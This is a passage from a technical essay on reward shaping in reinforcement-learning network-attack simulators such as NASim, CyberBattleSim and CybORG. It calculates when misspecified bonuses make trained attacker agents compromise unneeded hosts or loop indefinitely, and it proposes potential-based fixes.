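With the correct potential, the shaping rewards add up to zero on both plans, so the direct plan stays ahead by 1.97 however large b is. The agent still receives shaping rewards along the way, such as 0.99b for taking the pivot, but they are cancelled when it takes the goal. Taking the side host brings 0.98b because the agent gains the discounted potential of holding two hosts, 1.98b, and loses the potential of holding one, b. Müller and Kudenko (2025) describe this immediate subtraction in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*.

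The same figures can be read as a loan. The agent borrows b for each host it takes and repays it at the end of the episode. Without interest, the agent would profit from borrowing early, because a later repayment weighs less in the return. The factor γ in the formula adds interest of 1 per cent of the potential per step. The side host brings 0.98b instead of 0.99b because the agent also pays 0.01b in interest for holding the pivot one step longer.

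### Leaving out the terminal condition

Suppose the designer applies the formula on every step but forgets to set the potential to zero at the end. The goal state then has a potential of b if the agent holds only the pivot and 2b if it also holds the side host. The shaping reward on the last step is nearly zero, so the agent keeps almost all the shaping rewards it received earlier. The detour now yields 0.9605b more in shaping rewards than the direct plan, which outweighs the loss of 1.97 when b is greater than about 2.05.

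The mistake therefore gives almost the same result as the plain one-off bonus, even though the designer has used the theorem's formula throughout. The threshold is slightly higher because the final potential, which remains after the cancellation, is discounted from the end of the episode, whereas the agent collects a one-off bonus as soon as it takes the host.

Each additional side host delays the final potential as well as the goal, and the final potential grows with the number of hosts, so the threshold for b rises from 2.07 for the second side host to 2.26 for the tenth. The all-or-none result therefore no longer holds. With b = 2.1 and plenty of side hosts available, the optimal agent compromises three of them and then goes for the goal.

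The terminal condition prevents this by deducting 2b from an agent that compromised the side host and b from one that did not. A fixed deduction at the goal would not prevent it, because both agents would lose the same amount.

### Leaving out γ

The designer could instead subtract the bonuses at the end but omit γ, using Φ(next) − Φ(current). The agent then gains b for each host it compromises and loses b for each at the end, so these terms sum to zero without discounting. With discounting, they sum to 0.01b for the direct plan and 0.0298b for the detour, a difference of 0.0198b. The detour has the higher return when 0.0198b exceeds 1.97, which means b must exceed about 99.5.

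A short identity explains the result:

Φ(next) − Φ(current) = [γΦ(next) − Φ(current)] + (1 − γ)Φ(next).

The part in brackets is the correct shaping reward, which cannot affect the choice. The remainder is a reward for holding potential, equal to (1 − γ)Φ(next) on every step. In the loan analogy, this is the interest the designer has stopped charging. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026), a study of agents that navigate small grids, rearranges the same identity to split the correct shaping reward into plain progress plus (γ − 1)Φ(next).

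On this network, an agent that holds the pivot and takes the side host ends the step with two hosts, so its holding reward for that step is 0.02b. That reward must exceed 1.99 to justify the extra step, just as a one-off bonus must. The threshold for b is fifty times as high as for a one-off bonus only because the agent receives 2 per cent of b for the step instead of all of it.

Unlike a one-off bonus, however, a holding payment does not run out. Once the agent has both hosts, it can repeat a scan or take some other useless action and earn another 0.02b in holding payments, at a cost of 1. The comparison is the same on every later step, so above 99.5 the agent also gains by postponing the goal for ever. The actual payments make this plain. Suppose b is 110. Taking the goal brings 99 but forces the agent to pay back 220, for a total of −121. Waiting for ever costs 1 per step, which comes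 to −100 after discounting. The agent does better by never reaching the goal and so never repaying the loan. (If the episode had a step limit and the agent had to repay at the limit too, its best plan would be to take the goal with its last action.)

The threshold of 99.5 applies to a network with one side host, and few designers would value an ordinary host that highly, since it is about the value of the goal. The threshold is lower with more side hosts because holding payments add up over hosts. With thirteen side hosts, the agent can eventually collect 0.14b per step. The first few may not make up for the reward lost in taking them, but they bring the agent closer to that rate. Once b is above about 15, the optimal agent takes all thirteen and then waits for ever.

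The sign of the potential also matters when γ is left out. If Φ were −b for each non-goal host the agent does not yet hold, the shaping would penalize the agent at each step for every such host instead of rewarding it for each one it holds. On the network with one side host, the shaping rewards would then total 1.99b for both plans, so no value of b would favor the detour. The choice between these two potentials does not affect the optimal policy under the correct formula, but without γ it determines whether a large b can keep the agent from the goal.

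A milder form of the same error is to use a γ other than the agent's own, which *Learning to Run with Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Demonstrations from Video Data* (2020) rules out. Suppose a simulator computes the shaping reward with 0.99 and someone trains an agent on it with 0.95. The mismatch adds 0.04Φ(next) to the reward at each step. On the network with one side host, the detour then becomes better than the direct plan when b exceeds about 74, yet someone reading the simulator's code would find no mistake in the potential or the formula.

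### A test for any added reward

The same comparison works for rewards that designers add in other simulators. A reader who knows the reward, the cost of an action and the discount factor can ask three questions:

1. Does the agent pay the reward back by the time the episode ends, in every way the episode can end?
2. Does the reward apply the agent's own discount factor to the potential of the next state?
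3. If either answer is no, does the reward for an extra step exceed c + (1 − γ)(V − c)?

The reward must subtract a shaping bonus when the episode ends, as well as when the agent reverses the progress that earned it. Klimov's *lunar_lander.py*, a practice environment in which an agent lands a spacecraft, does only the second. Its reward includes the change in a score for position, speed and tilt, with 10 points for each leg that touches the ground. If a leg leaves the ground again, the agent loses the 10 points. But on the final step the program replaces the whole reward with +100 or −100, so it never subtracts the score the agent has built up. The program also omits the discount factor γ when it calculates the change in score. Because the score is mostly negative, this omission penalizes the agent for taking time rather than rewarding it.

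In an attack simulator without a defender, the agent normally keeps every host it takes, so potential-based shaping has to subtract all the bonuses at the end. A bonus that is never subtracted also does less damage here than in tasks where an agent can undo its progress and repeat it, because the agent can collect the bonus only once per host. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested the kind of bonus that had sent the simulated bicycle round in circles. None of their 20 training runs with this bonus produced an agent that learned the task, and the trained agents went in loops in nearly every episode.

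If the agent later gives back the reward, with the correct discounting, the reward's size does not affect which policy is optimal. Otherwise the size matters, and the reader has to work out how much the agent keeps from one extra step. For a one-off bonus, this is b, or pb if the attack can fail. For a potential without γ, it is (1 − γ)Φ(next), calculated for an agent that holds every host it can reach, because the reward for holding hosts grows with their number. If even this amount is below the threshold, neither a detour nor waiting can be worthwhile. If it is above, the agent may still have to take many hosts before the reward makes up for its losses, so the reader has to add up the whole plan, as in the example with thirteen side hosts.

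Raising the discount factor γ can make unneeded compromises optimal even if the reward stays the same. Suppose a simulator gives 3 for each new host and 50 for the goal, and subtracts 1 for every action. At γ = 0.95, the bonus threshold is 3.45, and the optimal agent goes straight to the goal. If a researcher raises γ to 0.99 so that the agent will plan further ahead, the threshold falls to 1.49, and the optimal agent breaks into every equally easy side host first.

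## NASim and its successors: bonuses for newly compromised and newly discovered hosts

Schwartz developed NASim under the supervision of Hanna Kurniawati, and later papers cite the simulator as Schwartz and Kurniawati (2019). When action a takes the network from state s to state s′, the reward is

R = value(s′, s) − cost(a),

where value(s′, s) is the value of any machine the agent newly compromised in that step, or zero if there was none. Because only new compromises count, each host's value is a one-off bonus.

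If only the sensitive hosts have value, R is the task reward, and the agent has no incentive to compromise side hosts. In the five-host example with targets worth 1,000, if one target is left and an action costing 1 would take it, first running an unneeded exploit with a cost of 3 lowers the return by about 13 at γ = 0.99. Of that, 10 comes from the delay.

In networks that a designer writes by hand, an ordinary host is worth 0 by default, according to NASim's tutorial *Creating Custom Scenarios*, which does not mention a discovery bonus. The tutorial's running example is a three-host network called "tiny". Two of the hosts are targets worth 100 each, and the third is the only one that faces the internet, so the network has no side hosts. According to Schwartz's *Network Attack Simulator*, the project's download page, "tiny" is also the only network for which the software includes a trained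 agent to watch. That demonstration therefore cannot show an unneeded compromise, whatever the reward.

### The generator's default values

NASim can also generate networks automatically, with different defaults. NASim's *Scenario Generator* gives each of the two sensitive hosts a value of 10 and every other host a value of 1. It adds 1 to the reward for each newly discovered host. Every action subtracts 1 from the reward, exploits always work, and there is no step limit.

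The value of 1 for an ordinary host and the discovery bonus count as shaping here, because NASim's goal appears to be compromising only the sensitive hosts. The download page gives a broader goal for the "tiny" network, compromising every host with a non-zero value, and Schwartz's thesis similarly speaks of all machines with positive value. By that standard every host in a generated network would be a target. But according to NASim's *Environment*, the reference page for the main program, an episode ends when the agent has compromised all sensitive hosts, or when it reaches the step limit if there is one. The program also calculates a theoretical maximum score, for which it assumes an agent that exploits the sensitive hosts and only one host in each subnet on the shortest path to them. Both details fit the narrower goal.

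Compromising many hosts is sometimes the intended goal. Becker, Reti and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Penetration Testing*, extended NASim with scenarios in which the attacker aims to get root access on as many machines as possible. In one of them, three of the four machines can be compromised, so an agent that compromises all three has met the goal.

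Under the narrower goal, the threshold from the three-host network shows whether the defaults make a side host worth taking. Suppose one sensitive host is left, the agent can take it in one action, and γ is 0.99. The threshold is then 1.09, as in the earlier network whose target was also worth 10. The default bonus is 1, so compromising a side host for its own value lowers the agent's discounted return. This holds for any discount factor below 1, because the bonus covers the cost of the exploit but not the delay in taking the sensitive host.

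The margin is only 0.09, though, and it comes entirely from discounting. Many researchers score trained agents by adding up their rewards without discounting. An agent that compromises every side host with one exploit each then gets the same score as one that goes directly to the target.

### When discovery pays for a break-in

The discovery bonus changes the result because one scan can reveal several hosts. According to NASim's *Actions*, the agent runs a subnet scan from a host it has already compromised, and by default it needs only user access there. The agent can therefore earn the bonus without compromising another host. But if some hosts are visible only from a side host, the agent has to compromise it to collect the bonus for them.

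Let n be the number of new hosts the scan reveals. Going directly to the target has a return of 9. The detour takes a side host, scans from it and then takes the target. Its return depends on when the agent receives the side host's value of 1:

at first access: (1 − 1) + 0.99(n − 1) + 0.9801 × 9 = 7.83 + 0.99n

only at root access: −1 + 0.99(n − 1) + 0.9801 × 9 = 6.83 + 0.99n.

In the first case, the detour is better once the scan reveals two new hosts. In the second it takes three, assuming the exploit gives only user access. (The agent could then escalate to root for another 1, but the escalation also costs 1 and delays the target.)

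The documentation points to the second rule. According to the tutorial, the agent receives a host's value on gaining root access, whether or not the host is sensitive. The reference page on actions is less exact and ties the value to a successful exploit. The release notes on Schwartz's download page remove most of the doubt. Since version 0.9.0, an agent with any level of access can see what a host is worth, so that it can decide whether getting root is worth the time. That decision would make little sense if the agent had already received the value. The figure is therefore three for exploits that give user access and two for those that give root directly, which NASim also allows.

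Whether a side host can reveal three new hosts depends on the layout. In the design Schwartz describes, the generator puts one host in an outward-facing subnet, one in a sensitive subnet, and the rest in user subnets of up to five hosts. The user subnets form a tree, with at most two directly below each one. One target is in the sensitive subnet and the other is in a user subnet at the end of a branch. A 16-host network needs only three user subnets, one at the top and two below it. If a scan reveals the hosts in neighboring subnets, an agent that scans from the top subnet has found every host, so a side host can't reveal any new ones.

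A network of 37 hosts has room for seven full user subnets. The target's branch contains three of the six below the top, and the other branch contains the remaining three, of which one leads to the other two. An agent that compromises a single host in that one and scans from it discovers ten new hosts. With the target already in reach, this detour has a return of 16.73, against 9 for the direct attack. Under the task reward alone, the detour has a return of 6.83. The default reward therefore makes it optimal to break into a host that the goal does not need. (This is a calculation from the documented values, and nobody appears to have tested it on trained agents.)

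The agent has no reason to compromise the ten hosts it has found, because scanning from them would reveal nothing new and their own value of 1 is too low. A discovery bonus can therefore justify compromising one host in each subnet that contains enough undiscovered hosts, whereas a large enough compromise bonus makes the optimal agent compromise every equally easy side host.

The agent has to make any detour before it takes the last sensitive host, because taking that host ends the episode. Discounting favors collecting the larger rewards first, so the detour will usually come immediately before the last target, and researchers should look for it there.

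These figures assume that the agent knows how many hosts a scan will reveal, as it might after many episodes on one network. On an unfamiliar network, it has to use the expected number. It may also not know where the targets are, in which case it could need to compromise a host and scan from there to complete the task.

### StochNASim and NASimJax

Two successors, StochNASim (the simulator from the 2025 study by Simon and colleagues) and NASimJax (2026), keep the structure of NASim's reward and change the numbers. Both add V_d to the reward for each host that a subnet scan newly discovers, and V_h for a successful privilege escalation, which gives root access. The last row of the table, calculated from the other rows, gives the number of new hosts a scan must reveal before a side host is worth compromising when one known target is left.

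| | NASim generator | StochNASim | NASimJax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a sensitive host | 10 | 100 | 50 |
| Value of any other host | 1 | 5 | probably 0 |
| Bonus per discovered host | 1 | 1 (assumed) | 1 |
| Cost of an exploit or escalation | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Cost of a scan | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Discount factor | 0.99 (assumed) | 0.99 (assumed) | 0.995 |
| New hosts needed | 3 | 6 | 8 |

StochNASim gives a reward of 5 for an ordinary host, compared with NASim's 1. To collect it, the agent needs both an exploit and an escalation, whose action costs total 6. Each fails one time in ten, which raises the average total to 6.67. Compromising an ordinary host for its own value therefore loses 1.67 on average before discounting, and it is a loss at any discount factor. Because the 5 is too small a reward for compromising side hosts to change the optimal policy, whether it belongs to the task is a less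 pressing question.

Discovery bonuses don't make the detour through a side host worthwhile on networks as small as the ones Simon and colleagues used. A scan in StochNASim requires root access, so the detour takes an exploit, an escalation and a scan. At γ = 0.99 and with V_d at NASim's default of 1, it is worthwhile only if the scan reveals at least six new hosts. (Simon and colleagues don't list V_d among their main parameters.) Their largest networks have eight hosts. When only one target is left and the agent has discovered it, the agent also knows of the side host, the other target and the host it entered through, so at most four hosts remain to be discovered.

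In NASimJax, an agent probably earns nothing for compromising an ordinary host. The formula that Simon and colleagues give adds V_h for "a successful privilege escalation" without saying on which host, but elsewhere they call V_h the sensitive host reward. They also divide all rewards by V_h times the number of sensitive hosts, which they describe as the theoretical maximum return. An agent could easily exceed that maximum if it earned V_h for every host.

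The verdict depends heavily on this reading. If ordinary hosts give no reward, a side host is worth taking only if a scan then reveals at least eight new hosts when scanning requires root access, as in StochNASim, or five when user access is enough, assuming that exploits always work. Such finds should be uncommon. The largest networks in the experiments spread 40 hosts over 16 subnets, and the densest of these connect each subnet to about two others on average, with two or three hosts in each. A typical scan would therefore reveal about five hosts at most, some of them already known. On the other reading, a side host would bring a reward of 50, well above the roughly 6.5 needed to make it worth taking, so the optimal agent would take over every host it could before finishing. Anyone who trains agents in NASimJax should check the released code on this point.

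The learning algorithm also matters, because Simon and colleagues tuned the discount factor separately for each one. Their PPO agents mostly used 0.995. For PQN, a form of Q-learning, they chose 0.975 for networks of 16 hosts. At that value, a scan would have to reveal eleven new hosts instead of eight.

Dividing the rewards by a constant does not change which policy is optimal on a given network. But the divisor differs between networks, and the agent does not know at the start which network it is in. When it has to choose an action that suits several possible networks, those with few sensitive hosts count for more than they would without the division. The division could therefore change how much the agent explores, though it does not obviously favor side hosts.

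### NASimEmu: no bonuses and no fixed end

*NASimEmu* (Janisch, Pevný and Lisý, 2023), also built on NASim, can transfer agents from simulation to a network of virtual machines running real software. The agent receives a small penalty for each step and a positive reward only when it gains privileged access to a sensitive host. There is no bonus for ordinary hosts or for discovery, so no shaping could encourage the agent to compromise hosts it doesn't need.

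In NASimEmu, the agent must also decide when to stop, using a special action. Taking the last sensitive host does not end the episode, because a real attacker, Janisch and colleagues argue, would not know there were no more to find.

This makes more break-ins relevant to the task. Suppose the agent has taken every target it knows of and can reach one more host, which is sensitive with probability q. An exploit gives it user access, which is enough to see whether the host is sensitive, and if so it can escalate. With each action costing 1 and a sensitive host worth 100, trying the host is better than stopping when

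−1 + 0.99 × q × 99 > 0,

which means when q is above about 1 per cent. With a sensitive host worth 10, q has to be above 11 per cent. (These values are illustrative.) An agent that breaks into dozens of ordinary machines in this setting may be following the task reward exactly. The break-ins are not goal-irrelevant, because the agent could not have ruled out those machines beforehand. A designer who finds that excessive would have to raise the cost of an exploit or lower the value of a target, and both would change the task.

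In some NASimEmu scenarios, the probability that a host is sensitive depends on its subnet, so an agent with enough experience could learn to be more selective by avoiding subnets where hosts are unlikely to be sensitive.

In their experiments, Janisch and colleagues limited episodes to 20 steps and left the question of stopping to later research. If an agent can't stop early and every step has the same penalty, exploiting a side host lowers its return no more than repeating a scan does. Once the agent has run out of useful actions, the task reward therefore neither encourages nor discourages a needless break-in. If the agent can stop, each unneeded action adds a penalty that it could have avoided.

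### Negative values for honeypots

A honeypot is a decoy machine that defenders set up to attract and detect intruders. Since version 0.8.0, NASim has let designers assign values to individual hosts, and the tutorial suggests a negative value for a honeypot. That version also added a small network with a honeypot. *GAIL-PT* tested its agents on small NASim networks with and without a honeypot, and Janisch and colleagues also mention using a negative value to model one.

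A honeypot's negative value is an added reward that is not potential-based, because the agent never gets the loss back. It is meant to change the optimal policy, so the theorem is not a reason to avoid it. The designer has decided that a good attack avoids this machine, so the penalty belongs in the task reward along with the values of the targets. The task return must then include the penalty when it is compared with and without the honeypot. A host that was needed before the penalty was added may not be needed afterwards.

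In the three-host network, going through one pivot to a target worth 100 had a return of 97.01. Suppose the pivot is a honeypot with a value of −v, and the agent can also reach the target through two ordinary hosts, for a return of 95.04. If v is above 1.97, the longer route is better, and the agent compromises more machines to avoid the honeypot. If there is no other route, the agent still goes through the honeypot unless v exceeds 97.01, in which case its best option is to give up.

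The rule about root access weakens this penalty. In NASim, an agent with user access to a host can attack others from it. If negative values, like positive ones, apply only when the agent gains root access, it can break into the honeypot with user access, see that the value is negative and continue from there without incurring the penalty. A real honeypot would probably have raised the alarm by then. To keep the agent out, a designer would have to apply the penalty at first access or make sure that every exploit against the honeypot gives root.

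### The discovery bonus as a potential

A designer who wants to encourage exploration without making side hosts worthwhile can turn the discovery bonus into a potential. Let D be the number of hosts the agent has discovered. While the episode is running, set

Φ(s) = V_d × D,

and set Φ to zero when the episode ends. A scan that reveals n new hosts then has a shaping reward of

γV_d(D + n) − V_dD = V_d[γn − (1 − γ)D].

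Any other action that leaves the episode running has a shaping reward of −(1 − γ)V_dD, and the action that ends it has −V_dD.

Suppose an agent under NASim's defaults has already discovered five hosts, and a side host would reveal three more. If the agent goes directly to the target, the shaping reward is −5. If it takes the detour, the shaping rewards are −0.05 for the exploit, 2.92 for the scan and −8 for taking the target, which also add up to −5 after discounting. The ranking of the two plans therefore depends only on their task returns, which are 9 for the direct attack and 6.83 for the detour. The direct attack is better however many hosts the scan would reveal, although the agent still gets an immediate reward of almost 3 for a productive scan.

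NASim's *HostVector* already stores what this potential requires: whether the agent has discovered each host and how much that discovery is worth. The potential also works when the agent cannot see the whole network, because it depends only on hosts the agent has already found. The shaping reward therefore reveals nothing the agent has not learned from its scans.

The designer must check two signals to meet the terminal condition in NASim, one for reaching the goal and one for reaching the step limit. In NASimEmu, the potential must also drop to zero when the agent chooses to stop. Otherwise, the agent could discover as many hosts as possible, then stop and keep the bonuses.

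One practical drawback is that shaping can subtract a large amount on the last step. If the agent has discovered all 37 hosts of the larger network, taking a target worth 10 brings a total reward of 10 − 1 − 37 = −28 on that step. Finishing is still optimal, because waiting forever would bring an even lower return, but an agent early in training could learn to avoid the target. The designer can prevent this by setting the potential to −V_d times the number of hosts not yet discovered. Scans that find new hosts still raise the potential, and the last step adds V_d for each undiscovered host instead of subtracting V_d for each discovered one.

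## CyberBattleSim and CybORG: rewards for owning many hosts and for holding them

NASim's agents attack a network to reach a few particular hosts. In CyberBattleSim, which Microsoft released in 2021, the usual aim is to own many hosts, so fewer compromises are unneeded. In CybORG, the simulator behind a series of public competitions, the CAGE challenges, each compromised host counts toward the score again on every step. These repeated rewards can make it worthwhile to compromise a host the goal does not need, even if each reward is tiny.

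### What CyberBattleSim rewards

The attacker in CyberBattleSim starts with one infected host. It can run a local attack on a host it owns, run a remote attack on a host it can see, or use stolen credentials to connect to a host and take it over. Braut (2024) lists the reward values from Microsoft's code in a Zagreb master's thesis, *Treniranje agenata za provođenje napada u simulatoru CCS korištenjem okruženja CyberBattleSim*. A new successful attack earns 7, minus its cost. Each newly discovered host earns 5, each credential 3 and each property of a host 2. The reward also depends on the host's value, which the network's designer sets. The negative rewards are −1 for repeating an attack, −10 for a wrong password or a connection that a firewall blocks, −20 for a failed local attack and −50 for a failed remote one.

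None of the bonuses is potential-based, because the agent never loses them later. Whether they are shaping rewards depends on the goal, which Microsoft describes loosely. According to Microsoft's *Gamifying machine learning for stronger security and AI models* (2021), which announced the simulator, the attacker tries to maximize its cumulative reward by discovering and owning hosts. Read literally, this makes every bonus part of the task. The project's home page, Microsoft's *CyberBattleSim* (2021), says only that the attacker should take over a portion of the network. In its main example, on a chain of ten hosts, the attacker wins by owning all of them or by pushing the network's availability below 80 per cent. Its test commands set other goals, such as owning a fifth of the hosts or reaching a total reward of 50. None of these goals specifies a particular host.

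### Whether the penalties reach the agent

The penalties can discourage detours only if the agent receives them, and in the original release it probably did not. Walter, Ferguson-Walter and Ridley (2021), in *Incorporating Deception into CyberBattleSim for Autonomous Defense*, report that ToyCTF, a small practice network that comes with the simulator, had no negative rewards. They had to change the code to penalize agents for touching decoys. Their report is consistent with Braut's list of penalties if the program calculates the penalties and then replaces any negative reward with zero.

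Kunz, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents*, write that an attacker loses reward for an impossible action, which seems to contradict the cut-off at zero. But they also added a layer of code that can penalize invalid actions, which they would hardly have needed if the simulator already did so. The cut-off is therefore likely, though anyone relying on the penalties should check their version of the simulator.

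Setting negative rewards to zero changes the reward function by adding back each penalty. This change is not potential-based, since it adds back 50 for a failed remote attack but only 1 for a repeated one.

For a detour that the agent knows will succeed, the cut-off makes little difference, because the only cost of a successful attack is its own, and the 7 usually covers that. It makes a large difference to guesses. Suppose the agent can take its goal, worth 100, with one action that ends the episode. At γ = 0.99, one step of delay then lowers the return by 1. The agent could first try a remote attack on a side host. If the attack has a cost of 1 and reveals one credential, it brings 7 − 1 + 3 = 9 when it works. If the agent receives the penalty of 50 for a failure, the attempt is worthwhile only when its chance of success is above 86 per cent. With the cut-off, a chance of 11 per cent is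 enough. (Attacks in CyberBattleSim have fixed outcomes, so these chances describe what the agent knows, not luck.)

### When the whole network is the goal

If a client wants to know how much of a network an intruder could take, the task reward should include the value of each host. In its CyberBattleSim experiments, *Unveiling the Black Box* (Goel, Moore and colleagues, 2025) defines the attacker's objective as the sum of the values of all compromised hosts. Its example values are 100 for a domain controller, the server that manages a network's accounts, and 10 for a workstation. At these values, forty workstations are worth as much as four domain controllers, so an agent that takes over forty workstations is doing its task.

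C-CyberBattleSim, a 2025 extension of Microsoft's simulator, makes the goal an explicit choice. According to C-CyberBattleSim's *Threat Models and Reward Function*, users can train an agent for control, disruption or discovery:

| Goal | What the agent should do | When the episode ends |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Own as many hosts as possible | The agent has root access on every host it can reach and control |
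| Disruption | Disable as much of the network as possible | The agent has disrupted every host it can reach and stop |
| Discovery | See the whole network, then collect and extract its data | The agent has found every reachable host, made it visible and extracted its data |

Under the control goal, the agent must take every host it can control, so potential-based shaping has no needless break-ins to prevent. Shaping could still lead the agent to compromise too few hosts. The reward in C-CyberBattleSim is a weighted sum of bonuses minus a weighted sum of penalties, and one of the penalties grows with distance in the numerical space that the program uses to represent the scenario. This penalty is meant to improve the structure of that space, which is unrelated to how well the agent attacks. If the penalty were large enough, the optimal agent might leave a distant host alone even though the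 goal requires taking it.

Some compromises can be unneeded under the disruption and discovery goals. Under the disruption goal, a host that the agent can't disable and that leads to no others is a side host. Under the discovery goal, the agent may need to break into most hosts to reach their data, but it doesn't need more access than the data requires. C-CyberBattleSim offers bonuses for owning hosts and for gaining higher privileges, among others. If a user gives these two bonuses a positive weight while training for disruption or discovery, the bonuses are shaping rewards, and a large enough weight makes the unneeded compromises optimal.

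A goal that counts hosts falls in between. Braut's example configuration ends the episode when the attacker owns at least six. Each host counts toward the six, and the agent can't own a seventh because the episode has ended. The discovery bonuses can still make it optimal to delay taking the last host and run more attacks on the hosts it already owns. A large reward for winning counteracts this. Walter and colleagues used 5,000, so at γ = 0.99 each step of delay reduces its discounted value by about 50, which is more than the reward for most single actions under Microsoft's bonuses.

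### One target, with the same rewards

Now suppose a user wants only the domain controller but keeps Goel and colleagues' example values. The 100 is the task reward, and the 10 for each workstation becomes a shaping reward. Assume that the agent can take the domain controller in one action, that negative rewards are cut off at zero, that γ is 0.99 and that taking a workstation requires two actions, one to steal a credential and one to connect. If the domain controller ends the episode, the returns are

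direct: 100

one workstation first: 0 + 0.99 × 10 + 0.9801 × 100 = 107.91.

The detour is better even without Microsoft's bonuses. With a credential attack that earns a reward of 9, as before, the detour's return rises to 116.91. The same is true of each further workstation, so the optimal agent takes all of them before attacking the domain controller.

The optimal attack depends as much on how the episode ends as on the reward values. If taking the domain controller also brings a winning reward of 5,000, the direct attack returns 5,100 and the detour 5,017, even with the bonuses included, so the direct attack is optimal. If taking the domain controller does not end the episode, the agent gains nothing by delaying that step or by stopping after it. Kunz and colleagues ran episodes of up to 2,000 steps. With so much time and no penalty for actions, the optimal agent takes the domain controller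 early and then every workstation it can reach. A user who wants only one target therefore needs a winning condition that specifies it, which the goals in Microsoft's examples do not provide. Walter and colleagues wrote such a condition for what they call key terrain, the most valuable asset on the network.

The discount factor can also reverse the result. Microsoft's sample run uses γ = 0.015, and Walter and colleagues used the same value for one of their learners. At that value, a reward loses 98.5 per cent of its weight with each step of delay. In the three-host network, the optimal agent took every side host when (b − c)/(1 − γ) was greater than V − c. Walter and colleagues gave rewards of 1,000 for each host and 5,000 for winning, and subtracted 1 for each action. With these rewards, in a network where each side host takes one action, V − c is 5,999, while (b − c)/(1 − γ) is 99,900 at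 γ = 0.99 and 1,014 at γ = 0.015. The optimal agent would therefore take every side host at the higher discount factor and none at the lower one.

But this protection is fragile. If three pivot hosts still stand between the agent and the target, starting with a side host lowers the agent's return by only 0.02 out of about 1,014 at γ = 0.015. A learning algorithm is unlikely to detect such a small difference. The low discount factor also gives a distant target almost no weight, so the agent mostly picks whichever available host has the highest value.

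Microsoft's standard CyberBattleSim networks, ToyCTF and CyberBattleChain, are poor tests of whether a reward leads a trained agent to take hosts it doesn't need, because nearly every host in them is a pivot host. Walter and colleagues inferred the best attack path through ToyCTF and found that the attacker had to own the whole network to reach the most valuable asset at the end. In CyberBattleChain, the hosts form a line, and each one holds the credentials for the next.

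Nyberg, Berglund and colleagues (2026), in *The MAL Simulator*, instead trained an attacker to find and access designated sensitive data at the lowest estimated cost. It did so at a lower cost than the search methods they compared it with, including on networks not used in training. As in NASimEmu, this kind of reward does not encourage the attacker to take side hosts.

### A bonus that the defender renews

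CyberBattleSim gives the agent a reward of 7 for a new attack, which according to Braut means the attack's first success since the host was last reset. Microsoft's simple defender periodically looks for infected hosts and reimages them, which reinstalls their software and removes the attacker. The agent can then retake the host, repeat the attack and collect the reward again.

If the attack has a cost of 1, each repetition brings 6. Suppose the defender cleans the host often enough for the agent to do this once every five steps. At γ = 0.99, with other actions free because of the cut-off, repeating the attack for ever is worth

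6/(1 − 0.99⁵) = 122.

That is more than a target worth 100, so the optimal agent never takes the target and instead repeats the same cycle, like the simulated bicycle. This too is calculated from the printed values, not observed. A potential based on the number of hosts owned would prevent this, because losing a host would lower the potential and cancel the earlier reward.

### CybORG: a payment on every step

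In CybORG, an attacker scored on the same terms as the defender can gain from a compromised host without attacking it again. The second CAGE challenge, CAGE 2, used a network with five user machines, three enterprise hosts, three operational hosts and an operational server, which is the attacker's final target. The Alan Turing Institute's *cyborg_plus_plus*, a corrected version of the simulator with a guide to its workings, lists what the defender loses on each step:

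- 0.1 for each compromised user machine or operational host
- 1 for each compromised enterprise host, and for the operational server
- 10 while the attacker is disrupting the operational server, which the challenge calls "impact"

The defender also loses 1 each time it restores a host, whichever host it is.

These are the defender's scores. The standard attackers in CAGE 2 follow fixed scripts and don't learn from a reward. One, B-line, knows the network and takes the shortest route to the operational server, so it never touches the three operational hosts. Another, meander, explores each subnet before moving on. Both can achieve impact, so many of meander's compromises are unnecessary for that goal.

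*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Cybersecurity* (Landolt, Würsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a zero-sum game as the usual setup for a learning attacker, which gains whatever the defender loses. In CyberBattleSim, Kunz and colleagues instead gave the defender the negative of the attacker's last reward. Reversing the sign of the CAGE 2 score gives the attacker 0.1 or 1 on every step for each host it holds, and 10 on every step of impact. These are rewards for holding hosts, like those that result from leaving γ out of potential-based shaping.

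Without discounting, a reward of r on each of the T remaining steps adds up to rT. A user machine held for 100 steps at r = 0.1 therefore earns 10, as much as one step of impact. With discounting, the total is r(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ), or 6.3 for the same machine at γ = 0.99. In either case, the reward acts like a one-time bonus for taking the host, which is larger the earlier the agent takes it.

### An episode of 100 steps

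This example uses the CAGE 2 values and assumes a 100-step episode with no defender and no discounting. The attacker needs three actions to take a host. It looks for services, exploits one and raises its privileges. The reward for holding the host starts with the third action. The shortest route goes through a user machine and two enterprise hosts to the operational server, where one more action causes the impact. According to the Alan Turing Institute, the impact then continues until the defender restores the server, so the attacker doesn't have to repeat the action and can use the rest of the episode to take other hosts.

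| Step | What the attacker gains | Payment per step | Steps paid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | User machine (pivot) | 0.1 | 98 | 9.8 |
| 6 | Enterprise host (pivot) | 1 | 95 | 95 |
| 9 | Enterprise host (pivot) | 1 | 92 | 92 |
| 12 | Operational server | 1 | 89 | 89 |
| 13 | Impact | 10 | 88 | 880 |
| 16 | Third enterprise host (side) | 1 | 85 | 85 |
| 19–34 | Three user machines and three operational hosts (side) | 0.1 each | 67–82 | 44.7 |

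An attacker that stops after causing the impact collects a reward of 1,165.8, and going on to take the seven side hosts adds another 129.7. Because no action carries a penalty, the optimal attacker takes all seven.

Here, unlike in NASim, the attacker does better to take the side hosts after the target, because the impact does not end the episode. A CAGE attacker would lose 10 in reward for each step it delayed the impact. If it were one action away from causing the impact, taking the third enterprise host first would lose it 30. That would still be better than never taking the host if more than 32 steps remained, but taking it after the impact is better still. For a user machine, the same delay would be better than never taking it only if more than 302 steps remained.

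If the score is the task reward, none of these compromises is goal-irrelevant. This reading makes sense for a researcher who wants the strongest possible opponent for training a defender, since the defender loses points for every compromised user machine. If the goal is only to disrupt the operational server, the task reward is the 10 per step and the other rewards are shaping. Compromising the side hosts after the impact is then goal-irrelevant, because the attacker could have achieved the same task return with fewer compromises.

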